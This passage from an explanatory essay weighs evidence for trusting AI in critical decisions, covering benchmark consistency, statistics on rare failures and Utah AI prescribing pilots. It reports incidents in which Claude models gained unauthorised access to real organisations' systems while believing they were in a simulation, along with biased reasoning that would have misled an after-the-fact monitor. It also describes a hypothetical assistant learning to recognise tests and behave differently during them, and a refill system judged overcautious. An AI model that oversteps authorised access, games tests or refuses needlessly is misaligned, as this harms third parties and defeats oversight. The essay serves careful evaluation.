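The models in both of these older studies are obsolete, and those Payne tested were no longer the leading ones by late 2026. The simulations are hard to interpret as evidence of how well models weigh costs and risks, because nobody knows the right choice in a fictional crisis. They are better evidence of how stable a model's advice is, since an adviser that changes its recommendation when only the wording changes must be wrong at least some of the time.

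### Getting simple questions right every time

Newer evidence on consistency comes from much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people can usually answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names, order or layout but test the same skill.

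The Google researchers gave each question to 18 models six times, without tools. A model's ordinary score is the share of attempts it gets right. The stricter score is the chance that it answers a whole family correctly four times over, which takes 16 right answers out of 16. If a model got a question right c times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all right is

[c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3)] / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

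One mistake in six attempts lowers this from 1 to 0.33. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions.

The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single attempt, but averaged 86 per cent on the strict score. The table's last column shows what each model's strict score would be if its mistakes occurred at random.

| Model | One attempt (%) | All 16 right (%) | All 16 right if mistakes were random (%) |
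|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 23 |

Every model did much better than it would have if its mistakes were random, because it tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were repeated failures of this kind. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Asking a model the same question several times would expose the intermittent mistakes but not the consistent ones.

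A second model might not catch the mistake either. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three questions in the family had 11 wrong attempts in total.

These figures exaggerate how often models fail at ordinary simple tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People were right only 90.8 per cent of the time on the original questions in the final set, even though the researchers had removed any question that fewer than three of four people could solve. If people's mistakes fell at random, someone with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only 21 per cent of the time. The researchers never gave one person the same question twice, so the true figure is unknown, but the results do not show that people are more consistent than the best models.

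People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest skills, though people found both easy. About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. Because people and models found different things hard, a person is a more useful check on a model than another model would be, at least where images matter. On families that used only text, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent on the strict measure.

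Longer reasoning improved consistency. Raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 63.1 to 80.5 per cent, and almost all of the gain came from text and symbols rather than pictures. Refusals explain part of Claude Opus 5.5's low score. It refused to answer in 1.6 per cent of attempts, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent.

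*Humanity's First Exam* provides less evidence about calibration. Claude models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14 per cent for Google's models and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. Such responses would be a useful warning if they were less common when the models were right, but the researchers did not examine the correct answers.

In 8 per cent of wrong attempts, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle after the researchers had changed the key condition, or it accepted a false premise. These are small-scale failures to recognise an unusual situation.

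### Failing to notice that a test was real

The same kind of failure did real damage in 2026. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in security exercises built by an outside company. They had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

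A model in that position has to notice that its instructions no longer match what it sees, and then stop or ask. The four models varied widely in how far they did this. Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying case, kept writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real, wrongly decided that they were a copy of the internet, and stopped when it later realised they were real. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model usually carried on, so its stopping may have been luck. Anthropic has examined the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth.

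In July Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault. It describes one problem as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

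Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without anything that had come before. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real than the model was during the task. Mythos 5 could evidently weigh the evidence, but it did so worse in the middle of runs that lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with all its earlier work in its context. More memory of the task would not obviously have helped, and the memory it had may have made its judgement worse.

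Better recognition that the surroundings were real might not have been enough to stop Mythos 5, either. When Anthropic edited the record to make this clearer, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it still took harmful actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

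In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 per cent may overstate how often they would attack a real target. Anthropic does not expect such behaviour in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has given METR, an evaluation organisation, access to the records for an independent investigation.

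Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly wrote that nothing was real, which led the monitor to the same conclusion.

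## What evidence would justify trusting a model with critical decisions?

Anthropic learned a good deal about Mythos 5 by rerunning the incident and changing one thing at a time. The wider dispute about memory, experience and judgement needs similar tests, and both sides should agree beforehand which results would count against their position. Otherwise critics can dismiss any success as imitation, and optimists who see a model fail can expect the next one to fix the problem.

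### Nine tests

| Claim | Test | Counts for the critics | Counts against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Delayed use: state a fact once, then weeks later set a task that depends on it | The system does no better than a copy that never heard the fact | It does about as well as a copy with the fact in its context window |
| Memory | Correction: change the fact | It uses the old version, or keeps conclusions drawn from it | It uses the new version throughout |
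| Memory | Deletion: ask it to forget the fact, then try to extract it | Its answers still depend on the fact | Nobody can tell it from a copy that never heard the fact |
| Experience | Give it new tasks with and without its earlier experience | No gain, or a gain only on repeated tasks | A gain on new tasks of several kinds |
| Experience | Withhold its notes | Its score falls back to the starting level | Much of the gain survives |
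| Judgement | Have it and experts decide the same unseen cases before anyone knows the outcome | It does clearly worse, especially on unusual cases | It does at least as well, including on unusual cases |
| Judgement | Calibration: compare its confidence with its results | It is often wrong when it is nearly certain | Its confidence matches how often it is right |
| Judgement | Refusal: include cases that lack vital information or rest on a mistaken instruction | It answers everything, or refuses at random | It stops or asks in those cases and decides the rest |
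| Judgement | Stability: change irrelevant details, then relevant ones | Irrelevant details change its decision, or relevant ones do not | Only relevant details change its decision |

The memory tests apply to complete systems, because a frozen model without a memory store is bound to fail the first one. A frozen model is also bound to fail the test that withholds its notes, but an employer who never removes the notes can ignore that test. Passing it makes the deletion test harder to pass, because a system that does well without its notes keeps its experience in its weights, where one customer's facts are hardest to remove.

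Checking a system's calibration takes more cases than one might expect. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, each with 99 per cent confidence. If it is well calibrated, it should get about 10 wrong, but chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. A system that is right only 98.5 per cent of the time would get about 15 wrong, so it could pass as well calibrated.

A system that refuses every case makes no wrong approvals, so testers have to count needless refusals too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that an AI system for renewing existing prescriptions declined to recommend renewal in 28 per cent of cases in its first five months. Doctronic's physicians considered 31 per cent of those decisions too cautious, which would be almost 9 per cent of all requests.

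None of the four judgement tests requires lasting memory, but researchers could repeat them six months later on new cases to see whether a frozen system's judgement has gone out of date.

### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure?

In critical decisions, the worst failures may be rare, and a clean record is weaker evidence against them than it looks. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is

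(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. With any higher rate, a clean record would happen less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
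| 500 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 decisions, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total. Even a system that fails only once in 20,000 decisions, half the permitted rate, has just a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

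Testers can save effort by concentrating on the kinds of decisions that could cause serious harm. If these make up one decision in 100, then 300 trials of them without a failure put their failure rate below 1 in 100, and the overall rate of serious harm below 1 in 10,000. This works only if the testers have identified every dangerous kind of decision.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 30,000 trials are 300 cases, each worded in 100 ways, and the model gets either every version of a case right or every version wrong. The test then contains only 300 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. Real models are less consistent than this, but Kelly and colleagues found that even the best ones tend to fail the same questions repeatedly.

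Correlated errors make a second opinion less useful too. If two checkers each miss 1 per cent of dangerous cases and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss one dangerous case in 10,000. If the second checker misses half the cases that the first one misses, they will both miss one in 200.

Changing conditions can make a test result just as misleading. Suppose one trial in 1,000 involves a new drug. A run of 30,000 trials without a failure includes only 30 such cases, so the failure rate for that drug could still be 10 per cent. If doctors then start giving the drug to one patient in ten, the overall failure rate could reach 1 per cent, a hundred times the limit that the test seemed to establish.

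### Systems that change after the test

The calculation covers only the system that was tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that developers usually freeze a model before evaluating it, so the results apply to the model people use until the next version. If a model keeps learning after release, its weights change, and people end up using a model that nobody has tested.

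The essay describes a hypothetical programming assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to its refusals usually have a good reason, so it learns to comply when they object. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. All of this can happen without anyone attacking the assistant. Its later learning changes the same weights as its safety training, so it can forget that training as it can forget anything else.

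Frequent testing only partly solves the problem, because a system that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests. It would also be expensive. A developer who updated a model every five hours, as often as Cursor evaluates new versions of Composer, would need more than 50 million trials a year to run 30,000 on each version.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats stored notes differently from changes to the weights, because the weights stay the same and an operator can delete a harmful document. But testing a model with an empty store doesn't show how it will behave with 5,000 notes. The imaginary assistant could drift in much the same ways with frozen weights, for example by saving instructions for exploiting a vulnerability, or a note that a certain user is a security professional and should never be refused.

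Notes are still easier to control than weights. An operator can compare the current notes with the tested version and restore that version exactly. But reading a note may not reveal its effect. The boundary rule in Cheng and colleagues' experiment looked harmless and passed its test, then damaged the agent's work on other kinds of program. And if every customer has a separate set of notes, testers can examine only a small share of the systems in use.

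The essay proposes four remedies for systems whose weights change:

- Set a limit on how far a model may drift from its tested state, and retest it automatically when it reaches the limit.
- Log what the model learns from each update.
- Separate the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour.
- Replace one-off approval with continuous certification.

It acknowledges that none of these is fully developed. A drift limit needs a good measure of how far the model has changed, because a small change to the weights could alter one important decision and leave nearly everything else the same. Similar safeguards would be easier to apply to notes. An operator could save each version of the notes and rerun a fixed set of critical cases before adopting a new version. The harness could also control permissions separately, so no note could grant the agent new powers.

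Test results can stop applying even to a system that is completely frozen, because the conditions around it change. Test results for any system therefore need an expiry date, and its operator needs a plan for when they no longer apply. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes an "autonomy safety case" for medical systems, which links what a system may do to evidence from the place where it works. The operator would restrict or suspend the system if the conditions behind that evidence no longer held.

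### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying a version of this gradual approach. In a one-year pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments, and only to adults without severe acne. It uses facial images and structured clinical data to choose the treatment.

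For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes this review as weekly, whereas ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) cites the company's plan for a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. Before each new stage, the system must meet safety targets that include 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

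The first stage is a reasonable test of agreement. A system that agrees with physicians 90 per cent of the time overall would have only about a 6 per cent chance of agreeing in at least 95 of 100 cases. This stage is a poor test of harm, though, because the physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone. In the second stage, the system acts alone for the first time. If that stage included 500 patients and none had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. Topical acne treatments rarely cause serious harm whoever prescribes them, so a clean record might reflect the safety of the drugs more than the system's judgement.

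If there were ten bad prescriptions in the third stage, a 10 per cent sample would have about a 35 per cent chance of missing them all (0.9¹⁰), though something else might bring them to a physician's attention. The stages are worth having because they can reveal common mistakes while there are few patients. They cannot establish that serious failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, or that the system would be safe with other drugs. If Nolla substantially changes the model, the count should start again.

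According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Doctronic's system can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians will review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. That is an average of six or seven reviewed patients per drug, so physicians could easily miss a failure specific to one drug.

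Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of whether a system is right, and the result depends on how agreement is counted. Doctronic's physicians initially agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals its system recommended. The figure rose to 97 per cent after a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Nobody reviewed the approved cases a second time, so the second review could only raise the figure. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, provides a more useful comparison. It reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

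### The standard for human professionals

Doctors can practise without first making 30,000 flawless decisions, but they must pass exams, work under supervision and then stay within a defined scope, and they can lose their licence. In *AI clinical judgment is what AI chatbots still lack*, Lazarus (2026) argues for a comparable standard for autonomous medical AI, with authorisation that expires and depends on its performance. Lazarus, a psychiatrist, asked the chatbot from Utah's renewal pilot about his own low iron stores. It didn't ask what medicines he took, and it recommended a consultation "given your symptoms" although he had described none. One conversation is weak evidence about the whole system, but it shows a failure that an exam that supplies all the facts would miss.

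Exams are weaker evidence for a model than for a person. An examiner can assume that a candidate who diagnoses rare diseases can also count the tablets in a photograph, whereas models sometimes fail at tasks that people find easy. But a tester can give a model far more cases than any doctor could sit through, and the result applies to every identical copy. The copies also share any flaw, so the same error could affect thousands of clinics at once.

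A direct comparison with doctors would be more practical than trying to rule out every rare failure, but it would still need many more patients than Utah's first two stages. Suppose doctors and the system each make the wrong choice for 5 per cent of patients. A trial would need about 5,900 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the system is no more than one percentage point worse.

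Some proposals would give AI a licence of its own. Utah's slides include a "digital residency" as one of several possible models for future rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would give a company a two-year provisional licence. To graduate, the system would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". That standard is sensible, but the bill would also issue the provisional licence automatically if the state took more than 90 days to decide, so a company could start treating patients based on its own sworn statement.

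Utah's draft law of 24 November is stricter about supervision. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a "meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to assess each output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards or giving the reviewer too little time would not count. Only the first stage of the acne pilot meets this definition. Later checks can still show how often the system fails, but they come too late to stop the prescription under review.

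### Who decides what is acceptable?

Tests can measure how often a system fails, but people have to decide how much failure to accept. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95, 80 or 70 per cent accuracy is good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. A trial could compare the algorithm with current care and count the missed cases and false alarms. Whether the algorithm is good enough would still depend on how many false alarms a hospital should tolerate to catch one more case.

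Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to how a model reaches its decisions, so none of the nine tests could prove them wrong about what judgement is. A hospital can compare the results of using a system without settling that question, but it has to decide who is responsible for the system's mistakes. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a system that wrote a million prescriptions would get about 100 wrong.

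Utah has settled part of the liability question by contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. It also specifies that the state does not endorse the technology. The draft law would go further by treating anyone who controls an autonomous system as a health care provider and letting a patient recover full damages from any one controller.

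In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello explains that courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI prescriber has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association wants to divide responsibility among physicians, developers and health care organisations.

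Evidence about an AI's reliability can affect whom people blame. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the case, 56.3 per cent sided with the plaintiff. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9 per cent did, but only 48.8 per cent did when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.
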